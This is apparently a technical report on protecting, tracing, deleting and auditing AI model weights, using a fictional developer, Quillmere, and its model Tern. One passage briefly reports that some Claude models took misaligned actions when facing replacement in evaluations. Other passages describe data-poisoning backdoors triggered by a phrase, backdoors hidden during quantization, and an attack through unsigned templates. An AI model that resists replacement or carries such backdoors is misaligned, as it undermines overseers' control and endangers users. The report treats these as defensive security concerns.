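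Verification software can also be faulty. In early 2026, Phala, the company behind dstack, disclosed that its verification library had left out a mandatory check on the Intel component that signs attestations (Phala, 2026). Microsoft's mail system had similarly verified a token's signature without checking the issuer. Phala has fixed the flaw, but a record containing only "attestation enabled" would have looked the same before and after the fix.

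### Four entries for the record

Quillmere adds four entries to Tern's record for every place where the weights are readable.

| Entry | What Quillmere writes | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | Exact CPU and GPU models, with a list of serial numbers | Known attacks affect particular generations |
| Firmware version | Oldest version accepted for the CPU, the GPU and the TDX software | A later flaw may affect only some versions |
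| Attestation policy | Approved software; listed CPUs, each paired with its own GPUs; Secure Boot on; debug mode off; no key if any check fails or can't finish | "Attested" means little unless the reader knows what the service checked |
| Physical-access assumptions | Locked cages; two technicians for any work inside a machine; no logins for technicians | The chip makers leave this protection to the operator |

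The settings in the policy are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at startup. This was reasonable for a speed test, and they disclosed it. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode for some detailed timings. A record that read "H100 with TDX" could be accurate and still omit both settings.

TEE.fail required control of the machine's operating system as well as access to its memory. Quillmere keeps administrators out of the cages and gives technicians no logins, so nobody has both. When technicians open a machine, the company removes it from the approved list until a second team has inspected it.

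Staff should also test the policy, for example by requesting the key from a genuine Intel server that isn't on the list. If the service refuses, Quillmere can change the administrator's entry in the matrix to "None; would also need physical access". The entry for Tern 2.1 should include the date of that test.

### Signing the files

Confidential computing hides the weights from the server's operator, but it doesn't show that the server loaded the right ones. Someone with access to the main store could replace Tern with an altered version, and the key service would release the key as usual. Model signing, which attaches a digital signature to the model's files, lets the server detect the change.

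The main open tool for signing models is from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version, which works with models of any format and size. For example, Tern 2.1 might consist of 250 files of 4 GB each, plus a few small settings files. Signing it takes three steps, and checking it takes a fourth.

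1. The tool computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the hashes into a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The 250 large files add 250 × 32 = 8,000 bytes of hashes.
3. The signer signs the manifest with a private key. One signature on a few kilobytes then covers the full terabyte.
4. Before loading the model, the server checks that the signature comes from the expected signer, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If a file is missing, added or different, the server doesn't start.

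The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to a login identity and records them in a public log. Sigstore suits published models, but a public log could show competitors when Quillmere finishes a new version of Tern, so Quillmere signs Tern with a key pair in an HSM. The key needs its own lifecycle record, since anyone who stole it could sign altered weights.

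The manifest has to include small files such as templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on models whose publishers had signed only some of the files, such as the weights. The attackers changed the unsigned templates, which set the text that surrounds a user's message. Signing the whole bundle and verifying the signature when the model runs would have stopped the attack.

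### Checking at the right moment

Kliukovkin measured how long it takes to recompute hashes for a large model. Downloading a 140 GB file took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 percent to the download time, while hashing it afterwards in a separate pass brought the total to 57 minutes, or 53 percent more. He didn't measure the signature check, which takes extra time.

Kliukovkin also proposed rules for checking models in KServe, though its developers had not yet adopted them. The server should refuse to start if the signature file is missing, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature. This rule lets an attacker take the service offline by deleting the file, which he accepts as the lesser harm. The check must also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute an older version of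 Tern with a known weakness, and its genuine signature would pass.

The files can still change after the check. Kliukovkin reduces this risk by giving the model server read-only access to the files. Tern's recorded hashes are of the unencrypted contents, so the confidential VM has to do the check itself, after it decrypts the weights and before it passes them to the GPUs.

Publishers sign models more often than users check the signatures. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalog, but according to Kliukovkin, users still have to check the signatures by hand when they deploy a model. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing tool, says that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the signing format. The listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the software as alpha, meaning an early version.

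### Tracing a model to its base weights

One signature covers one set of files. To show where a deployed model came from, Quillmere signs a record each time it makes a new version. For ordinary software, a framework called SLSA already defines such provenance records. They contain the identity of the system that did the work, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything it used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Adapted to Tern, with hashes shortened to two characters, the records look like this:

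| Version | Hashes of the inputs | What the job did | Hash of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 2.0 | Training data, 51 | Original training run | 3e |
| Tern 2.1 | Tern 2.0, 3e; fine-tuning data, c8 | Fine-tuning on November 3, 2026 | b7 |
| Tern 2.1, 8-bit | Tern 2.1, b7; calibration file, 90 | Quantization | d4 |

An investigator who finds the 8-bit version on a server computes its hash, d4, and looks up the matching record. That record lists b7 as the input, which leads to Tern 2.1, and from there 3e leads to the base weights. If the hash had been d5, no record would match, and the investigator would know that the file had changed or that somebody had made it outside the approved process.

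If Quillmere discovers that someone poisoned fine-tuning data c8, it can also follow the chain in the other direction to find every version that depends on that data. Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to datasets for this reason, and expects that doing so could automate much of the work after a compromise.

A *bill of materials* lists a product's components. For a model, it names the base model, the datasets and the software. Sharif discusses two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, in a proposal (not a standard) submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. He objects that they record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. An unsigned list is still useful for finding affected models, but anyone who can edit it can change a model's recorded history.

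### Repeating a step to check it

A signed record that the 8-bit version came from Tern 2.1 is only a statement by whoever signed it. The strongest check is to repeat the quantization and compare the hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether outsiders could do this for 198 of the most downloaded quantized models on Hugging Face. None came with a complete record of how its publisher had made it. For up to 148, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so the missing information was about the software and machine used.

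They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these models. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. When they added the format used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of the eight matched exactly on x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. The zero out of 198 therefore reflects poor records rather than models that are impossible to reproduce.

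Calibration files were harder to reproduce. They contain statistics that the quantization program uses to determine which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 parts of the resulting model. Quillmere should therefore keep the original calibration file and record its hash, along with the program version, compiler settings, processor type and format of each part, so that a second team can repeat the quantization on a separate machine.

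Repeating a fine-tuning run is much more expensive, and the result often differs slightly even when nobody has tampered with it, so Quillmere has to rely on the signed record and the training logs for that step.

### What a valid signature cannot show

Suppose an engineer adds examples to the fine-tuning data that make Tern 2.1 write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The training job runs normally, the custodian signs the result, and the hashes match on every server. The signature shows that the files haven't changed since the custodian signed them, but the tampering happened earlier.

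A signature also can't show that the signer was honest. As Liu and Tsai note, someone who hides a backdoor while quantizing a model can sign the result as validly as an honest person. Repeating the quantization would expose the tampering, because the hashes wouldn't match. It wouldn't expose the engineer's poisoned data, because an honest quantization of a bad model reproduces its flaws.

Attestation has the same limit. It can show that a server loaded approved software, but if that software has a flaw that leaks weights, the key service will still release the key.

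Quillmere can reduce these risks by deciding who signs and when. The engineers who train a version don't sign it. The evaluation team tests the model and records the hashes of the files it tested, and the custodian signs only if the manifest contains the same hashes. This prevents anyone from swapping the files between the tests and the release. The insecure code would still get through unless one of the tests included the engineer's phrase, so the fine-tuning data also needs a named reviewer. The record for Tern 2.1 should include that name beside hash c8.

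## Evidence on deletion, and the case for keeping old weights

Quillmere can use a hash to check that a copy of Tern is the right one, but not to prove that a copy has been erased, because an empty folder looks the same whether the drive has erased the data or only stopped listing it. The exception for the checkpoint from step 180,000 expires on February 26, 2027. The head of training then has to delete 14 TB in two places and be able to show later that the deletion worked.

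### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual reference for erasing storage is NIST's SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. Its second revision, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. *Sanitization* means making access to data infeasible for a given level of effort, so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. Their July 2025 draft describes three methods. The final version has the same three, according to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software.

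| Method | How it works | What it withstands | The drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Software overwrites every location a user can address, or resets the device | Simple recovery through the ordinary interface | Usable |
| Purge | The drive's own commands erase all its memory or destroy its encryption key | The best laboratory techniques | Usually reusable |
| Destroy | Staff melt, burn or disintegrate the drive | The best laboratory techniques | Gone |

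Some familiar practices do not meet these definitions. Older procedures overwrote hard drives as many as 39 times, which Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against because it adds very little protection. They recommend shredding only for the least sensitive data because modern drives store data so densely. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

Clearing is too weak against a foreign intelligence service, so Quillmere allows only purging or destruction in its records. The final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) leaves most instructions for particular drives to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, according to NIST's announcement. A reader therefore can't tell from an entry like "erased to NIST 800-88" how a drive was erased, so Quillmere records the method, the technique and the standard for that type of drive.

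### What flash drives leave behind

Solid-state drives store data in flash memory, which can't be overwritten in place. When software changes a file, the drive writes the new contents to fresh cells, updates an internal map and leaves the old version where it was until it reuses the space. Drives also contain more memory than their stated capacity, and software can't address the extra memory.

Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), measured how much data survives erasure. They filled drives with a recognizable pattern, applied an erasure method, took the drives apart and read the memory chips directly. Their reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200.

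Of their 12 drives, eight reported that they supported the standard erase command. One of those encrypted its contents, so the researchers couldn't check the result. The other seven behaved as follows:

- Four erased their data reliably.
- Two erased only the first small block unless somebody had recently reset the drive, but they did report the failure.
- One reported success and kept everything. Its file system still opened normally.

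Overwriting a whole drive twice usually worked, although one drive still held about 1 GB of old data after 20 passes. All 13 procedures for overwriting single files failed, leaving as much as 75 percent of a file's contents. A magnetic eraser approved for hard drives had no effect on any of the seven flash chips tested.

Those drives are about 15 years old, so the failure rates are out of date. The single-file result is less dated because it depends on how flash works. It matters most to Quillmere, which wants to remove one checkpoint from drives that hold others.

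Later tests also found that ordinary deletion can leave data recoverable. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) reports full recovery of data deleted with Windows and Linux commands, and several copies of the same data on one device. In *SSD Forensic* (2023), formatting a SanDisk drive left nothing to recover, but after normal deletion most files were recovered intact, with their original hashes. The drive removed some deleted files on its own within hours, but it removed none from two of the four test sets within 12 hours.

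The survey *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) still describes software overwriting as ineffective on these drives. Newly bought equipment may also hold old data, since *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) cites reports of this on USB drives sold as new.

These later results concern deletion and formatting, so they don't measure how often a current data-center drive fails to carry out its dedicated erase command, the figure Quillmere most wants. Checking a drive after such a command used to be impractical because erasing can disrupt error correction and make every attempt to read the memory fail. SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, describes an addition to the NVMe interface standard that lets an inspector read the memory despite those errors. Quillmere should ask for this feature when choosing its next drives and test a sample.

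### When destroying the key is enough

Cryptographic erasure avoids most of these problems, because the encrypted data can stay on the drive. It usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the file. It works only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The software encrypted every surviving copy before writing it to storage.
2. No plaintext copy survives anywhere, including in memory, in crash dumps and in versions derived from the original.
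3. The company has destroyed every copy of every relevant key. That means the key that encrypts the data, and any key-encryption key that can still decrypt a surviving copy of it.

Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft rules out the method if encryption was turned on after sensitive data was already on the drive, or if nobody knows whether that happened. The encryption must also be strong enough to protect the data for as long as it stays sensitive. According to BitRaser, the final version sets the minimum at 128 bits.

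Key replacement makes the third condition harder to meet. Suppose Quillmere had replaced key-encryption key C-180 with C-181 in January. An older backup might still contain the checkpoint's data key encrypted with C-180. If Quillmere destroyed only C-181, someone with that backup and C-180 could still decrypt the data key, so the record has to list retired key-encryption keys until the data is gone.

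In the simpler case, C-180 is still in use on February 26. Two custodians destroy it in the HSM, the device confirms zeroization, and a test shows that neither stored copy of the checkpoint can be opened. The record gives a date and two names for every step. But an administrator had backed up the HSM in December, and an engineer had made a 4-bit version of the weights for a quick experiment. Neither entered the copy in the asset register.

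| What remains | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checkpoint in the main store | 7 TB | Unreadable without C-180 |
| Encrypted checkpoint in the backup center | 7 TB | Unreadable without C-180 |
| HSM backup containing C-180 | A few kilobytes | Anyone who can restore it can read both checkpoints |
| 4-bit version on a test server, unencrypted | 250 GB | A thief can run it at once |

Even if staff find and destroy the HSM backup, the 4-bit version remains. It accounts for less than 2 percent of the stored bytes:

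250 GB ÷ (14,000 GB + 250 GB) ≈ 1.8%

So Quillmere would have made more than 98 percent of the data unreadable without deleting the model. The thief couldn't easily resume training without the optimizer data, but would have a working model from before Tern's safety training.

The custodian should therefore search for copies before destroying the key. The search starts with the register, but it must also check for copies the register might have missed in the logs of jobs that read the checkpoint, large files on test servers, and the backup schedule of every HSM that ever held C-180.

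### What a certificate records

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend filling out a certificate for each storage device after it is sanitized. The certificate lists the device's maker, model, serial number, media type and source. It also lists the sanitization method and technique, the tool and its version, how staff verified the result, and where the device went next, if known. The person who checked the work adds their name, position, contact details and signature, with the date and place.

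This is good evidence about one drive, but as Chandramouli and Hibbard point out, a company that loses track of drives before they reach the erasure site will have certificates only for the ones that arrived. The test server in the example above would never have had a certificate, and the folder of completed certificates would not show that one was missing.

A certificate for a drive also doesn't match an asset very well. One drive may hold parts of six checkpoints, and Quillmere's inference servers spread Tern over many drives. After a cryptographic erasure, the drives may stay in service with other data on them. Quillmere therefore writes a second kind of certificate for the checkpoint itself:

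- **Asset:** Tern 2 run, step 180,000, with its recorded hashes.
- **Keys destroyed:** C-180 in HSM A, in HSM B and in one HSM backup, with the confirmation from each device.
- **Copies found:** two in the register and one outside it, each with the method used.
- **Search:** which logs and servers staff examined, and the dates the logs cover.
- **Test:** an attempt to open the remaining encrypted files, which failed.
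- **People:** the two who approved the deletion, and a third who checked it.

The search entry is the most useful for judging how far to trust the rest. If the logs go back only 30 days and the checkpoint is five months old, a reader can see that staff might have missed a copy made before the logs begin.

### Deletion in somebody else's data center

If a cloud provider ran Quillmere's backup center, Quillmere would see only a virtual disk. The provider would decide which physical drives hold the data, share those drives among customers, make extra copies in case of failure and replace worn-out drives. Quillmere wouldn't know the drives' serial numbers and couldn't take one apart, as Wei and colleagues did, or ask the provider to melt a drive that also holds other customers' files.

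For such storage, Chandramouli and Hibbard say that cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option. How well it proves deletion depends on who has the key. If the provider creates and stores the key, Quillmere can request its deletion but has only the provider's word that it is gone, perhaps supported by an auditor's report on the provider's general procedures.

Quillmere can do better by encrypting the checkpoint before uploading it and keeping the key in its own HSM. Quillmere can then destroy the key itself, after which a thief would have to break the encryption to use any pieces left on the provider's drives. According to NIST, the final version of SP 800-88 clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

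Keeping the key doesn't help with a model that runs in the cloud, because the provider's machines need the weights in readable form. In that case, the customer depends on confidential computing or on a contract that forbids copying. The contract should at least specify how long deleted data stays in the provider's backups and what document the provider issues afterwards. The engineering body IEEE has been working on a recommended practice for virtual and cloud storage, P2883.2, which SNIA includes in a list of standards.

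### When a regulator orders deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy models along with the data used to build them. CyberScoop counted five cases between 2019 and the commission's settlements with Amazon.

| Company | What it had to delete |
|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Algorithms derived even partly from data taken unlawfully from Facebook users |
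| Everalbum (2021) | Users' content, and any model developed even partly with it |
| WW International (2022) | Algorithms built on data from children who used its Kurbo diet app |
| Ring, owned by Amazon | Data products, including algorithms, from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |

Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* explains that the FTC did not let Everalbum keep what it had gained from the data. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022) describes the WW case, in which an app had signed up children as young as eight.

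The Everalbum case also provides the best account of how a company shows that it has deleted a model. According to Mintz (2024), a law firm, the company had ninety days to delete or destroy the affected models. In January 2022, by then renamed Paravision, it filed a compliance report confirming that it had done so. A company takes a serious legal risk if it lies in such a report. But a company that reports honestly can still be wrong, because it can only vouch for the copies it knows about.

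An order that covers models developed "in whole or in part" with certain data would be hard to follow without records of ancestry. If a regulator found that Quillmere had unlawfully obtained fine-tuning data c8, the company could use the signed records described earlier to trace c8 to Tern 2.1 and its 8-bit version. Tern 2.0 came before that data, so Quillmere could keep it. Without those records, the company might have to delete Tern 2.0 because it couldn't show that the model was unaffected. It would also have to look for distilled models trained on Tern 2.1's answers, and its lawyers would have to ask whether the order covers them.

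In 2026 the FTC seemed less keen on this remedy. Commissioner Mark Meador said on March 30 that people view the deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026) in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, though one commissioner's remark does not amount to a change of policy. The same day, the FTC settled with Match Group over about three million photos that its dating service OkCupid had passed to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 for training facial recognition. There was no fine, according to the lawyer Don Ho (2026) in *Three Million Dating Photos Trained a Facial Recognition AI*. The settlement was with Match and a subsidiary, so it would not directly bind Clarifai.

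Orders to delete data have continued. In June 2026 the commission told an education technology company to delete unnecessary data and limit how long it keeps the rest, after a breach exposed information on more than 10.1 million students, as Mealey's reported in *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

### Why some developers keep old models

The security case for deletion is that nobody can steal a model that no longer exists, whatever happens later to the company's staff, buildings or encryption. Secure deletion also ends the company's duty under the EU's code to protect the weights. A retired model earns nothing, and deleting it frees the people guarding it to guard something else.

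But deletion, like theft, can't be undone. A researcher who wants to repeat a Tern 2.1 experiment in 2030 will need the original weights, because retraining on the same data would produce a somewhat different model.

Incident investigators may need intermediate checkpoints too. Suppose users discover that Tern writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and that the fault dates from the original training run. If Quillmere still has all 12 checkpoints, and the behavior persists once it has appeared, engineers need at most four tests to find the stretch of training in which it began, since each test halves the possibilities. They can then search about a twelfth of the training data. With only two checkpoints left, they would have to search about a third.

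A lawsuit can also place a company under a *legal hold*, which requires it to keep material that may be evidence, even if its own policy sets an earlier deletion date. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise consulting the people responsible for record retention before erasing anything. An automatic deletion script for weights must therefore be able to check for a hold.

In November 2025 Anthropic publicly promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to preserve the weights of all publicly released models and all models in significant internal use. The promise holds for at least the company's lifetime, according to the wording quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*. One reason was that some users value a particular model, and researchers lose something when it disappears. Another was that in alignment evaluations, some Claude models had taken misaligned actions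 when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions potential risks to the welfare of the models themselves.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first of its models to go through the full retirement process, which includes an interview about the model's perspective on its own retirement. *Retired* here means withdrawn from regular service and doesn't imply that the weights were deleted.

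Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the promise and said it went further than anything he had seen at other labs, but he also wanted practical ways to preserve access to old models (*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*). Access costs much more than storage. Keeping two encrypted copies of Tern on a shelf takes a few drives and someone to check them, while Anthropic explained that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models.

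The welfare argument depends on whether a model has interests and, if so, whether storing weights that nobody runs serves them. People disagree about both questions, but a developer doesn't have to settle either to justify keeping a released model, because research and investigation are reason enough. The welfare argument would matter more for intermediate checkpoints, because few people would otherwise keep hundreds of them. The sentence Häggström quotes doesn't mention checkpoints.

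Much of the dispute also fades once a company separates keeping a model from keeping it online. While Tern is in service, Quillmere has up to 170 complete sets of its weights. Suppose it withdraws Tern, keeps the original and one backup offline, and retains two of the 12 checkpoints in two places each. Every checkpoint contains the weights twice:

2 + (2 × 2 × 2) = 10 sets

That is a reduction of 94 percent, and all ten sets can be encrypted and disconnected from any network. The remaining risk tends to shrink, because a thief gains less from a model once better ones are free to download. The exception is a model with dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, which stays dangerous even when newer models have it too. For such a model, Quillmere might keep one copy instead of two, or decide that the research value doesn't justify the risk.

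### A retention rule for each asset

Quillmere adds a *retention* field to the lifecycle record, next to "destruction". The field records why and in what form the company keeps the asset, and what event ends the retention. Its defaults differ by asset type.

| Asset | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Two encrypted offline copies for the life of the company; staff delete every serving copy within 30 days of withdrawal | Nobody can recreate them exactly |
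| Quantized versions | Delete at withdrawal; keep the hash, settings and calibration file | Staff can make them again from the original |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Delete 90 days after the run, apart from two that the head of training selects | High risk, and less use as time passes |
| API signing keys | Destroy the private key after its last use; keep the public key and logs for at least two years | The private key has no further use, but investigators may need to check old tokens |
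| Key-encryption keys | Keep for exactly as long as the data they protect | Early loss destroys an archive, and late destruction leaves it readable |
| Model-signing public keys | Keep as long as any weights they verify | Somebody has to be able to check the archive |

A legal hold overrides any deletion date in this table, and a regulator's order to delete overrides the promise to preserve. If a hold and a deletion order cover the same weights, the custodian can't decide alone. Lawyers have to ask the court or the regulator which to follow, and the weights stay offline with no access until they get an answer. Quillmere should include these exceptions in any public promise to preserve its models, so that it can obey an order without breaking the promise.

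Keeping released weights, which is the default, takes more upkeep than it seems to. Drives fail in storage, HSMs reach the end of their supported life, and the only employee who remembers the procedure may leave. Once a year, two custodians therefore decrypt an archived copy of Tern on an isolated machine, recompute its hashes, compare them with the record and clear the machine's memory. If the second copy fails the check, they make a new one from the first. They also confirm that W-21, or whichever key has replaced it, exists in two separate HSMs. Without the yearly test, Quillmere might not discover that a key was missing until an investigator asked for the weights.

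## What developers report and what auditors can check

Quillmere's custodians can decrypt an archived copy of Tern and check that it is intact. Customers, regulators and the public can't, so they have to rely on the company's word or on someone they trust who has checked. The same is true of real frontier models, whose developers have published many promises to protect weights but much less evidence that they keep those promises.

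### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures, known as ASL-3, that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic added more than 100 controls against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders, but did not claim that these controls would stop state hackers who specifically target the company.

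| Subject | What Anthropic reports | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encryption and restricted storage locations | How many copies exist, and who holds the encryption keys |
| Access | A physical security key, a stated reason, approval by a second person, and automatic expiry | How many people can ask, and how long access lasts |
| Output | "Preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth | The limit, and how long a theft would take under it |
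| Modification | Extra reviews and signed changes in code repositories that contain weights | Whether staff sign the weights files themselves |
| Deletion | Procedures for secure destruction of media | The method, and what happens to old checkpoints |
| API signing keys | Nothing specific in its list of security measures | Everything |

Anthropic was fairly open about weak points. It wrote that it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them, but didn't say how many there were. It reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, which measures effort but can't show whether the weights are safe.

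Anthropic's ASL-3 standard promises protection against employees who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not against those who have lasting access or can request temporary access. AI Lab Watch, a publication that tracks AI companies' safety practices, calls this exception dubious because a hacker who takes over such an employee's account gets the same access. Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring a second approval, so one stolen account isn't enough to obtain the weights. But the standard still doesn't promise to stop such an attack, and outsiders can hold Anthropic only to what it has promised.

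### Twelve policies side by side

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, sorted quotations from twelve companies' safety policies under nine headings, one of which is the security of model weights. All the policies except Naver's cover that subject. The comparison shows what each company had promised by December 2025, but METR did not visit the companies or grade the policies. Companies revise these policies, so anyone who relies on an entry below should check the current version.

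| Company | Promise about weights | Missing from the passages METR quotes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For models of "High" capability: defense in depth, access management, operational security, auditing and more | Which attackers these should stop |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels from 2 to 4, in line with RAND's scale, depending on what the model can do | The measures that make up each level |
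| Meta | Access for a core research team at high risk, and for a few experts at critical risk | How many people that is |
| xAI | Protection against theft by "a motivated non-state actor"; measures against distillation | How it protects the weights |
| Microsoft | Encrypted weights, restricted access and simulated attacks at high risk | The number of people with access |
| Amazon | Encryption of weights, intermediate checkpoints and temporary copies | How long the copies exist |

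Mistral is not among the twelve companies, but it has signed the EU's code and so must report on its security to the AI Office.

None of the quoted passages mentions API signing keys, explains how staff delete weights or gives the number of copies. METR shortened several quotations, so the full policies may contain more. Only Amazon's passage mentions checkpoints. It also refers to "FIPS 140-2 Level 3" protection for its encryption keys, but in 2024 Amazon had published a FIPS 140-3 policy for the hardware security module (HSM) in its key service. Amazon may have been using HSMs validated under both standards, and a certificate number would have settled the question.

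AI Lab Watch used the same kind of source as METR but set out to judge it. Its analysis is undated but was written after Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force. AI Lab Watch finds OpenAI's standard so vague that it would be hard to tell whether the company meets it, and says Google DeepMind's plans lack detail and any means of holding the company to them. It also objects that the policies aim for no more than about SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful models. That objection depends on how likely one thinks an attack by a leading state is, but the complaint about vagueness holds regardless, because nobody can check "access management" until the company defines it.

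### Secrecy and confidential review

Developers have legitimate reasons to be vague. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Quillmere keeps Tern's lifecycle record internal to avoid helping malicious actors.

The usual reply, which Anthropic itself proposes, is that a company can show the details to outsiders who keep them confidential and publish only their conclusions. Such a review could also help a company prove to its competitors that its security is strong, which AI Lab Watch notes is hard to do. Without that proof, each company may suspect the others of cutting corners and do the same.

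When a review is confidential, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, and they may still see very little. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's admission that the redactions included some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details could show others how to go faster.

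Readers can't tell how much a company has withheld by counting redactions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on evidence that the company had summarized but not published, and METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

Developers can publish much of what readers need to know about weight security while telling an attacker almost nothing useful. This includes the number of exports an auditor checked, the share of those exports that lacked approval and the number of exceptions past their end date. Developers can keep the locations of copies, the exact bandwidth limit and the names of custodians confidential.

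### Evidence of design and evidence of operation

An auditor can examine whether a control would work if everyone followed it, and whether people did follow it. SOC 2 reports, a format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, distinguish between the two. In a *Type I* report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the design of a company's controls as of one date. In a *Type II* report, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures.

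Suppose Quillmere requires two approvals for every export of weights. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the rule, checks the settings of the approval software and perhaps watches it refuse a request with only one approver. For a Type II report, the auditor examines a selection of the year's exports, and might find that engineers turned the approval software off for three days in July during an upgrade and that two exports went out in that time. The Type I report would have been correct but would not have shown this lapse.

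Anthropic lists a SOC 2 Type II report and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001. It doesn't specify in its ASL-3 report which systems the accountant examined or whether the tests covered access to weights. A company chooses the scope of a SOC 2 report, as it does for ISO certificates, so a reader needs to know the report's type, the period and systems it covers, and the failures it lists. Companies normally share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

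Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Their review is evidence about the controls' design. The policy in force when the company announced ASL-3, as quoted by METR, also called for "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness" of the controls. Such an audit makes sense only after the controls have run for some months, and the newest ones had very little history at the time of the announcement.

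### Following one export

On May 10, 2027, Quillmere sends the 8-bit version of Tern 2.1 to a new data center for a load test. The file is 500 GB, and its recorded hash is d4. An auditor who later picks this export would follow it through seven steps.

| Time | Step | Evidence | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:20 | An engineer requests the export | Request with the hash, destination, reason and an end date of June 10 | The lifecycle record, which lists permitted routes |
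| 10:05 and 11:30 | The custodian and deputy approve it | Two entries, each tied to a hardware login key | The staff list, to confirm that both held those roles on that day |
| 13:00 | Software makes an encrypted temporary copy on a transfer server | A new entry in the asset register | The transfer server's own storage log |
| 13:10–14:17 | The file leaves | Transfer log: 500 GB, one destination | The firewall's count of outgoing data |
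| 14:40 | The data center checks the file | Hash of the decrypted contents: d4 | The hash in the request |
| 15:00 | Staff register the new copy | Entry with a custodian and the end date | The drive in the data center |
| 15:10 | Staff erase the temporary copy | Certificate with the method and two names | A search of the transfer server |

The figures should also agree with one another. At 1 Gbit/s, 500 GB takes about 67 minutes to transfer, which matches the transfer log. If the firewall had counted 1,000 GB in that time, somebody might have sent a second copy elsewhere over a faster connection. The register should go from four copies to six while the temporary copy exists, and then to five. If it went directly from four to five, that would suggest that staff never registered the temporary copy, so nobody would have noticed if they had forgotten to erase it.

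The last column of the table matters most when different people control the two sources. An administrator of the transfer server could falsify both its transfer log and its storage log. If the network team runs the firewall and the administrator has no account on it, falsifying the firewall log too would require help from a colleague or a second break-in.

The auditor also has to pick some exports from the firewall's list of large outgoing transfers and look for the request behind each one. Starting from the requests will find exports that lacked an approval, but it will miss any export that nobody requested, which is how a theft would look.

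### How many exports to check

Suppose a share *p* of all exports has some fault, such as a missing approval, and the auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each pick misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that the whole sample looks clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 5 percent, that is 0.95²⁵ ≈ 28 percent for a sample of 25 and 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5 percent for a sample of 60.

| Share of faulty exports | Chance of missing the fault, n = 25 | n = 60 | n = 300 |
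|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |

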